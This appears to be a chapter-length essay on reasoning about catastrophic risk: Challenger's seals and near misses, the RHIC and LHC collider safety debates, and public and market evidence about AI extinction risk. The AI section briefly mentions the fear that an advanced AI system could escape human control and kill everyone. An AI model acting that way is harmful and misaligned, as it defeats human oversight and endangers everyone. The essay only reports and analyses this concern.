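The commission found that the officials who gave final approval did not know the engineers still objected. Nobody had invited a safety specialist to the discussion that evening.

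### Misconduct or routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident because she thought managers had broken rules under pressure. But she found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. She called what had happened the normalization of deviance, in which people come to regard a departure from what the design predicted as normal because they have repeatedly seen it do no harm.

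Each time engineers found damage to the seals, they reported it, studied it and concluded that the next flight could go ahead. They then compared new damage with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed none. Each increase in accepted damage was small, so nobody had to decide to fly with badly burnt seals.

Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why the evidence did not cause alarm sooner. Flights with damage were often followed by flights with less or none, which suggested that a repair had worked. Some incidents looked like flukes. Thiokol blamed the January 1985 damage partly on the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which seemed unlikely to recur. Other damage became so frequent that it seemed normal for the Shuttle. Engineers also found unexpected faults in many parts on every mission, and most of these never hurt anyone. If NASA had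 stopped for all of them, the Shuttle would hardly have flown.

The commission blamed individual managers more, particularly for keeping bad news from their superiors. Testimony from NASA's chief engineer supports this view. He said he would have insisted on a new design if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a reliable backup. Vaughan replies that everyone at the agency knew about the seals, but that the reviews concealed how serious the problem was. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis reached NASA headquarters as a single page, which reported the damage but described the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. Vaughan probably overstates how many people knew, since the chief astronaut said that nobody he knew had heard of the problem.

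Later events support her explanation. After the accident, the managers responsible for the decision moved to other posts or retired early, and NASA rewrote its procedures. In 2003 the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had been falling off for years, and different people at NASA had come to accept it much as their predecessors had accepted burnt seals. NASA had set up a new safety office after *Challenger*, but the safety staff at its centres still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check.

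Vaughan also points to pressure to launch on schedule, because NASA's funding from Congress depended on it. Managers grounded the Shuttle for obviously dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for faults that might be dangerous and that the vehicle seemed to tolerate.

### One in 100, or one in 100,000

People at NASA also disagreed about how likely the Shuttle was to crash. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

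The failure rate of past rockets supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that great care could bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

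The Shuttle's record before the *Challenger* disaster could hardly show whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it was 99.98%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have ended up only about 56% confident in the managers' figure. Yet officials treated each safe return as further proof that the seals were safe. The loss of the 25th flight was much stronger evidence. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at the engineers' figure, almost 900 times the 0.025% chance at the managers'. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

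Feynman compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. He particularly disliked their claim that the seals had a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third of the way to the point where a seal failed in tests. He wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its beams were not designed to crack.

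He found the same drift in the Shuttle's main engines. NASA originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two others had run for twice as long without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA let blades run for as long as the one that cracked soonest had run, and stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke.

Engineers and managers were less clearly divided over these engines. Engineers at the company that built them put the risk of failure at 1 in 10,000, those at Marshall at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Managers again said 1 in 100,000. Engineers can be overconfident about their own product too, but even the company engineers' estimate was ten times the managers'.

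In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price uses the accident to illustrate the rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

### Why near misses reassure people

Each flight that came back with burnt seals was a near miss, and experiments suggest that most people would have judged it as NASA did. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. They argue that managers count near misses as successes, so organisations learn less from them than from failures.

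In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, all the participants saw data on how often equipment failed, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. The researchers distinguish the statistical risk, which people can calculate from such data, from the risk people feel. Near misses lower the felt risk without changing the statistical risk, and people who feel safer take more risks.

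Suppose tests have shown that a vehicle's wheel breaks in one storm out of five. The vehicle has a 64% chance (0.8²) of getting through two storms unharmed, and if it does, the chance of a breakage in the next storm is still 20%. The Shuttle's managers were in a worse position because they didn't know the failure rate and already had burnt rubber from the seals as evidence against the design.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, extended the work to people facing a hurricane and to oil rigs in the path of a storm. They found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more cautious. A burnt seal that held could be seen either way, and Thiokol's engineers and managers disagreed about which it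 was.

These were decisions by individuals about imaginary hazards, and real close calls don't always make people complacent. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after people there had evacuated. In *Close encounters*, Dillon cites a study that found no sign that this false alarm had put them off evacuating when Hurricane Fran approached soon afterwards. Households facing a second storm also have no launch schedule to keep, whereas a NASA manager who called a near miss a warning would have had to stop Shuttle flights.

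### Losing interest and explaining away

American pandemic preparations lacked steady funding, and then politicians chose to spend less on them. NASA reviewed the Shuttle's seals, ran test programmes, set up a task force and gave the seals their own file in its tracking system. Some of the people who studied the seals most closely became the most alarmed, while others got used to the damage.

More attention is therefore a better remedy for lapses in pandemic funding than for problems like the Shuttle seals. A permanent budget would have kept laboratories staffed between epidemics, but another review of the seals might have approved the next flight, as the earlier ones did. NASA needed a limit on seal damage that the people under pressure to launch could not change. Its asteroid programme has something similar in the 1% rule for warning governments. The restriction on Shuttle launches was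 meant to work similarly, but the manager who imposed it could also lift it.

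## The collider debate: asteroid risk as a yardstick

In 1999 physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State had to judge a danger that probably did not exist but would have destroyed the Earth if it did. Nobody had ever observed it, whereas NASA's managers had burnt seals to examine.

The laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In July *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, a physics teacher, titled "Black Holes at Brookhaven?". The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that the collisions might conceivably produce something else, "strangelets", which he compared to a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He called a disaster "not plausible", but questions about the collider's safety soon multiplied in the media, according to *The Black Hole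 Case* (2009).

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. The revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, ruled out black holes because gravity in the collisions would be at least 10²² times too weak. It also considered whether a collision might tip empty space into a different state and destroy everything in it, but cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, had already caused about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions without doing so. Strangelets were harder to rule out than either of these.

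### How a strangelet could consume the Earth

Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained many strange quarks, a third kind. If it had a negative charge, it would attract and absorb a nucleus, which is positive. The strangelet would then capture electrons until it was negative again and attract the next nucleus. In the worst case, this would continue until the whole planet was a ball about 100 m in radius. A strangelet with a positive charge would repel nuclei and do no harm.

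This could happen only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough to come to rest, their stable form were negatively charged, and the collider could make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely, especially the last. Strangelets would be cold and the collisions extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. A model based on earlier experiments, with generous assumptions, gave a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ that RHIC would produce a typical dangerous strangelet in ten years.

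### What the Moon and the stars rule out

Theory might be wrong, so physicists also looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally. The Moon has no atmosphere to block cosmic rays, and iron nuclei in those rays have struck iron in its soil about 10²⁸ times. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets even very rarely, the Moon would no longer exist in its present form.

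Most strangelets made on the Moon would break up before they stopped. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by counting only one collision in a million, which leaves 10²². The chance of a disaster in each collision can't then be much more than 1 in 10²², or the Moon would probably have gone. RHIC's designers planned about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years, so the chance for the whole experiment is at most about

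2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 50 billion.

This counts collisions at much lower energies than RHIC's. If only collisions at RHIC's energy matter, there have been far fewer of them on the Moon, and the limit rises to 1 in 100,000. If the nuclei must also be as heavy as gold, the Moon provides no useful limit at all.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found another gap in the lunar argument. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at enormous speed, so any strangelet it produced would also move fast and probably shatter. RHIC's two beams would meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and survive. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. New stars would sweep up any slow strangelets from these collisions and later explode. Astronomers see no more than about five exploding stars per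 thousand years in a typical galaxy, which limits the chance of a disaster at RHIC to 2 in 100 million over ten years.

This argument has a gap too. A strangelet that lasted slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second could come to rest in the laboratory and start to grow, but the same strangelet made in space would decay long before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that observation alone gives no completely satisfactory limit under the worst assumption at every step. They thought such assumptions bent, if not broke, the laws of physics.

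### Upper bounds and the true risk

All these limits are upper bounds. They show how large the risk could be without contradicting what astronomers see, but they are also consistent with a risk of zero, which is what current theory implies if it is right. Calogero (2001), criticising the safety reports in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, argues that a bound too high to reassure anyone is therefore not a sign of danger and shows only that the argument behind it is not much help.

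But some physicists also treated the bounds as more reassuring than they were. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their bound allows a risk of 2 in a billion a year, and at that rate the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years would be about 63%.

The first version of the Brookhaven report described a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected, the revised report recalculated the bounds, dropped the phrase and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. It now based its case on theory. According to Kent, the US government had authorised the experiment partly based on the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to it.

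### Kent's 120 expected deaths

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked whether the bounds would be good enough without the theory. His test was to suppose that the true risk was as high as the bound allowed, and then to ask whether anyone would still run the experiment. For the bound from exploding stars, with a world population of 6 billion,

6,000,000,000 × 2/100,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

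The same calculation for the other bounds gives very different results.

| Evidence | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, counting low-energy iron collisions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon, counting only nuclei as heavy as gold | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, counting only collisions at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

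A strangelet would kill everyone, so a 2 in 100 million chance of that is more serious than an American's similar yearly chance of being killed by a shark, which few people worry about. Kent argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the expected number of deaths happening for certain. This assumes that a million deaths are at least a million times as bad as one, and that society should not prefer a gamble to a certain loss of the same average size. Participants in the urn experiments often preferred the gamble, but their choices are a poor guide to how a government should treat other people's lives.

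Kent thinks no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. If so, no government should have approved the experiment based on this bound alone.

Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel on the question and was one of the three physicists behind the bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He was right if he meant that nobody should expect 120 deaths, since the true figure may well be zero. But Kent was checking whether the bound was low enough, which calls for the ordinary calculation of expected loss.

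### A limit borrowed from radioactive waste

To find out how low a bound should be, Kent looked at what regulators already demanded elsewhere. British guidelines for burying solid radioactive waste said that a site's operators should keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below 1 in a million a year. The rule protected the people most exposed, usually between a few and a few hundred, and Kent reckoned that a typical accident would kill about five. The guidelines therefore tolerated about 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Spread over 6 billion people, that gives

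(5 × 10⁻⁶) / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Kent concludes that an acceptable limit on the risk of killing everyone should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even though a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ would mean an expected toll of one death every 170,000 years. The observational bounds are all far above this limit.

The result depends on three choices. It takes one unusually strict rule as the standard, although governments permit plenty of activities, including driving, that kill far more people. It counts no benefit from the experiment. It also assumes that a rule for a few people near a waste site can be scaled up to the whole world in proportion to the deaths. Kent's claim withstands some of these objections because he says only that accepting the collider bounds would be wildly inconsistent with at least some existing policy.

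Kent also calculated a stricter limit that counts future generations. If about 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, with lifetimes of 100 years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the present population, and it lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. He calls this step controversial. The waste guidelines required equal protection for future people, but protecting people who will exist is different from ensuring that they exist.

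### The appeal of the asteroid test

Several people who helped to set policy at Brookhaven and CERN considered a more lenient standard, the asteroid test, which requires only that a man-made extinction risk be smaller than the extinction risk from asteroids. Kent estimates the asteroid risk at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year, because the chance of a 10 km asteroid hitting Earth is 10⁻⁸ a year and the impact might or might not kill everyone. Some versions of the test require the man-made risk to be much smaller than the asteroid risk.

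Calogero, a physicist and former secretary general of the Pugwash Conferences, an organisation of scientists concerned with world affairs, favoured a cautious version of the asteroid yardstick. He would probably have approved a worthwhile experiment if someone could reliably guarantee that its risk of ultimate catastrophe was below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) a year, a ten-thousandth of the chance of a 10 km asteroid hitting Earth.

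The test is appealing for two reasons. First, no one can reduce every risk to zero, and Calogero observes that even breathing has some minute probability of ending the world. Some limit is therefore needed, and the natural risk provides one that physicists eager to run an experiment did not choose. Second, people already live with the natural risk. If it is 10⁻⁸ a year and an experiment adds 10⁻¹¹, the total rises by 0.1%, which no one could notice.

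But the test would not have settled the argument about RHIC. The bound from exploding stars, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is below the higher asteroid figure and above the lower one. The most favourable lunar bound, 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, is well below both asteroid figures but slightly above Calogero's limit. The other two lunar bounds exceed all three thresholds.

### Kent's objections to the test

Kent's first objection is that living with one risk does not justify adding another that could be avoided. Everyone now alive will almost certainly be dead within 120 years, and an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would add very little to the world's death toll, but nobody would accept that as a defence. The objection is strongest when people impose a risk on others without their consent, as a collider's operators would. The size of a natural risk does not by itself justify adding another, but the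 comparison can still help people grasp how small a number such as 10⁻⁹ is.

The second objection is that people can reduce the asteroid risk, so it is not a fixed natural background. Kent wrote this when governments were only considering countermeasures, and later surveys have strengthened his point. If astronomers' searches eliminated 95% of the risk, a limit of 10⁻⁹ a year would fall to 5 × 10⁻¹¹. An experiment could pass the test one year and fail it the next because astronomers had searched more of the sky, even though it was no more dangerous. A defender of the yardstick could keep the original figure, but would then have to explain why a risk that people had worked to remove should still count in the experiment's favour.

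Another difficulty, which Calogero's own arithmetic illustrates, is that the test covers only one activity at a time. If each of 6 billion people did something with a one in a trillion chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, the total risk would be 0.6% a year, and humanity would be unlikely to last many centuries. The test is therefore safer to apply to a few large machines than to anything that many people can do.

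Kent found that many thoughtful people accepted some version of the test and that equally thoughtful people thought it irrational. He concluded that without broader agreement, nobody could use it to justify putting the public at risk.

### The case for running the collider

The best reply to Kent is that the safety case did not depend on the observational bounds. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he had himself noted that flaws in the bounds do not affect the theoretical arguments. The assumptions under which the bounds fail also do not make strangelets more likely. For the collider to be dangerous, several well-supported expectations about strange matter would have to be wrong at once. Theory also suggests that strangelets would form more readily at lower energies, where earlier experiments had found none.

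Theory and observation might also be more convincing together. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that the theory is wrong in a way that makes dangerous strangelets possible, and that in this case the Moon's survival still limits the risk to 1 in 100,000. The overall risk is then at most

1/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in a billion,

or six expected deaths at Kent's population figure. The first number is invented, and a mistake in the theory might undermine the lunar bound too, since that bound relies on assumptions about how strangelets behave. Calogero gives a related warning about multiplying probabilities. If theory says that the chance of drawing a black ball from a box is one half, and repeated draws also suggest one half, the chance is still one half and not a quarter.

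Kent's calculations also leave out the benefits of research. RHIC made its last run in February 2026, after 25 years, and its data had led to more than 650 scientific publications, according to WSHU's *Brookhaven National Laboratory’s collider goes out with a bang* (2026). Kent accepts that such work has some chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, and that this chance need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. If so, his strictest limits may be too strict. But someone who appeals to benefits is saying that a risk is worth taking, whereas Brookhaven had told the public the risk was negligible.

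RHIC's safe record provides very little evidence for either side, since the Earth would have had a 99.99% chance of surviving even if the risk over the collider's lifetime had been 1 in 10,000.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The debate resumed over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Dar and colleagues had already calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for heavy-ion collisions there. That raises the upper bound on the risk to about 1 in 10,000 a year, and they advised finding a better argument. They added that if iron nuclei are as good as lead at making strangelets, the bound improves by a factor of about 10¹¹, to roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which is near Kent's limit.

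This time CERN began its review years before the machine was ready. Its first panel reported in 2003 that the LHC might produce microscopic black holes, but that they would evaporate before doing any damage. Some physicists questioned whether they would evaporate, and CERN set up a second panel in 2007, according to Physics World. Wagner, whose letter had helped start the alarm over RHIC, filed a lawsuit in Honolulu in 2008 (Dacey, 2010, *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth*).

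In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), the second panel, the LHC Safety Assessment Group, argued that microscopic black holes would evaporate, and that they would be harmless even if some were stable. Cosmic rays would have made stable black holes too, and the Earth and denser bodies such as neutron stars would have stopped them. Since those bodies still exist, the black holes must grow too slowly to matter. The panel found "no conceivable danger". This is a stronger kind of argument than the original case for RHIC, because the second part is meant to hold even if black holes don't evaporate.

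What probability of catastrophe would be low enough is still an open question. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent wanted institutions to agree on a limit before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. Calogero suggested that one team should assess the danger while a second tried to prove the experiment was unsafe, and that both should start before the laboratory had spent too much to consider cancelling.

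## AI extinction risk: what people say and do

The collider debate took place mostly among physicists, but fears about artificial intelligence (AI) have reached a far larger audience, partly because some of the people building it share them. Their main worry is that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to keep those systems working towards human goals. In the worst case, such a system would escape human control and kill everyone.

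### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

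DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. According to the preamble, experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to start a discussion and show how many others were worried. The signatories did not propose a law, a budget or a responsible body, so signing committed nobody to act.

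Giving AI risk the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war would also require less than it seems to, because most people rarely act on either danger and American funding for pandemic preparedness dwindled between scares. Someone could sincerely want AI risk to have that priority and still treat it as a background concern.

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that governments should set up institutions before AI caught them off guard too. This is an argument for delegating the risk to institutions. But the United States had institutions for pandemics before COVID-19 and was still badly prepared, so setting them up is not enough.

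The companies whose leaders signed the statement kept developing more powerful systems. Anthropic released Claude 2 six weeks after the statement appeared, according to a list of release dates in Andrews and Farboodi (2025), *Pricing Transformative AI*. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues infer from such conduct that most AI researchers must, at some level, regard extinction as remote. If researchers really thought it plausible, they argue, they would want to stop all AI research or have governments control it like nuclear weapons, and most want neither.

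The signatories' continued work on AI reveals little about how likely they think extinction is. A developer who is sincerely worried may carry on because they expect a rival to build the same system anyway and think that stopping alone would achieve little. Another might accept a small risk of extinction for the sake of new medicines, and a third may simply want the money.

### What the polls can show

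Pollsters have since put the statement's exact wording to other groups. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare three sets of answers:

| Who answered | When | Number of people | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience at Harvard, before a talk on AI extinction | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |

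The three polls used identical wording but covered different populations, so they can't be used to follow opinion over time. The two Harvard figures are more than 50 points apart, but that doesn't show that opinion at the university shifted in two years. Only four of the 89 people in the audience were undergraduates, and all 89 had chosen to attend an evening event about extinction.

Only the 70% figure, of the three, describes the American public. It probably overstates how much people care, because respondents only had to agree with a statement that called for no sacrifice. Asking people to name the country's most important problem would be a harder test, as it was for nuclear war.

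In June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 4,800 Americans to rate several possible effects of AI (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Respondents thought existential harm was clearly less likely in the next ten years than immediate harms. Bias, misinformation and job losses were among their most pressing concerns.

Respondents rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, which is odd if they were picturing everyone dying. The 1-to-10 scale may partly explain this. Someone who gives widespread job losses an 8 can give extinction at most a 10, although extinction would be far worse. These ratings can show which danger people think is more likely, but they can't be multiplied together to calculate an expected loss.

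The public does think AI could cause harm. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, from AI creating jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. The public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which most Americans worried about concrete problems such as losing jobs, but few worried much about extinction.

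These answers fit the definition of a background concern fairly well. Most American voters acknowledged the risk when a pollster described it, but other effects of AI worried people more. However, the poll and the experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and companies have since released several generations of more capable models, so concern may have grown.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions.

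Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if the companies developing it were largely unimpeded. The median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys rose from 50% to 70%.

The typical person changed far less than this suggests. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. If 44 of the 89 people were already in the higher ranges, the median would rise from 50% to 70% when just one more person moved up from the 40–60% range.

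The mean, which is less sensitive to such a step, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it. The biggest shift was among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom gave a higher figure afterwards and none a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answer and none raised it.

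The survey compared people's answers with their own earlier ones, so it can show that some changed during the evening. But the audience was self-selected, so the results can't be used to estimate what the public thinks. People who doubt that AI is dangerous had less reason to attend, and the audience's starting median was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this problem and several others.

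The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked twice. Some people may have felt they should give a higher figure after an hour with a speaker who believed the risk was high, although their answers were anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed by the talk. Soares was testing the effect of his own talk, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the study with a different speaker.

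Nobody asked the audience what they did afterwards. Americans who thought nuclear war likely seldom did anything about it, and *The Day After* drew attention to the subject only briefly. A survey of the same audience six months later would show whether their answers had lasted, but it would also need questions about votes, donations or careers to show that the risk had stopped being a background concern.

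### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Some critics think AI extinction already gets too much attention. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems, so work on a hypothetical superintelligence takes time away from surveillance, disinformation and the effect of AI on workers. They do not want research on extinction to stop, but they oppose making it a global priority.

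Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

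The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. There was no such fall in the third experiment, which had more American participants than either of the others.

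That is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't make an individual stop worrying about bias. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, since participants read only five headlines. It also doesn't test Richards and colleagues' main claim, which is about governments and research funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, also distinguishes between individuals and institutions, and treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

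In 2023, institutions addressed both extinction risk and other harms from AI. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. These few examples can't show whether the statement changed institutions' priorities, because nobody knows what they would have done without it.

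### What interest rates might reveal

Surveys record what people say about AI risk, but some economists have looked for signs of belief in how people save and borrow. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first took this approach in an online essay and then developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 20 years has little reason to save for retirement. The same is true of someone who expects AI to make everyone rich, because an extra dollar will matter less to her then than now. Both should spend more today, and perhaps borrow to do it. If many people thought this way, there would be fewer savings to lend and more demand for loans, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise.

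In its simplest form, the theory gives

real interest rate = impatience + growth ÷ σ,

where impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, growth is how fast their spending will rise each year, and σ is how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. If impatience is 1%, growth is 1% and σ is 1, the real rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%, far above anything seen in rich countries. The risk of extinction works like extra impatience, because it makes the future less likely to arrive.

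Chow and colleagues concluded from the low long-term real interest rates at the time that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or financial markets were badly underestimating it. "Transformative" here means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

The theory has some support from data on inflation-linked bonds, where real rates tended to rise when forecasters expected faster growth. But in comparisons of changes over five years, expected growth explained a tenth or less of the variation in rates.

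People also seem to plan less for the future when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite a study of Malawi in which people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people had good evidence about their own lives, and a warning about AI may not affect anyone as strongly. The studies of saving and nuclear war are a closer comparison, but their results are less reliable.

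### How much fear the market could show

Even if the theory is right, interest rates may not reveal a moderate fear of extinction. Suppose investors put the chance of extinction over the next 30 years at 10% and spread it evenly across those years. The annual risk is then

1 − 0.9^(1/30) ≈ 0.35%,

which should raise the real rate by about 0.35 percentage points. At the end of 2022 the ten-year real rate was 1.6% in the United States and −0.2% in Britain. Extinction would end both countries at once, so something else must account for the gap of 1.8 points, and it could easily hide an effect of 0.35.

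A belief as strong as the Harvard audience's would have a more visible effect on long-term interest rates. A 50% chance of extinction over 30 years would add about 2.3 percentage points. Low long-term rates are therefore some evidence that investors as a group did not put the chance of extinction within a few decades as high as 50%. They are very weak evidence about whether investors thought the chance was 5% or 10%.

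High rates would be ambiguous too. Andrews and Farboodi showed in their 2025 paper that extinction and limitless wealth have the same effect on asset prices in a standard model, since money is useless in both cases. A jump in rates could mean that investors had become much more fearful or much more hopeful about AI, or it could have other causes. A Reuters columnist suggested that long-term bond markets might be adjusting to companies' enormous spending plans for AI, while inflation caused by oil prices was also pushing rates up.

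### Objections to the theory

Some economists doubt that transformative AI would raise interest rates. Greater uncertainty about the future can make people save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Nicholas Decker argues, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), that AI may create much better things to buy, so a dollar would be worth more to its owner in the future and people would want to save it.

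Caleb Maresca models an economy in which households differ and AI can do most human work (summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. This can happen, for example, if the gains go to shareholders while people who rely on safe bonds expect to become poorer and save to protect themselves.

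These objections weaken the link between interest rates and growth much more than the link between rates and extinction. People have no reason to save for better goods if nobody will be alive to buy them. Chow and colleagues point out that fear of extinction would still raise rates in a model with new goods. However, the objections make low rates weaker evidence that investors expect AI to change little.

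The argument about extinction has its own problem, because people may not save as the theory assumes. Someone who thinks disaster is quite likely may still plan for surviving it, since her plans matter only if she does. Under the theory, she should still save somewhat less, because she is less likely to need the money. But many people save through a workplace pension they seldom think about, and few can get a large 30-year loan just because they believe the world will end before then. Any effect on the market would therefore have to come from professional investors.

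### Falling yields after new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how yields on US government bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the simple theory, yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth or fear extinction more.

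Bond yields fell, at some maturities by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around AI releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected human-level AI to arrive sooner. Andrews and Farboodi compared the pattern with what chance would produce and checked that no two or three releases were responsible for it.

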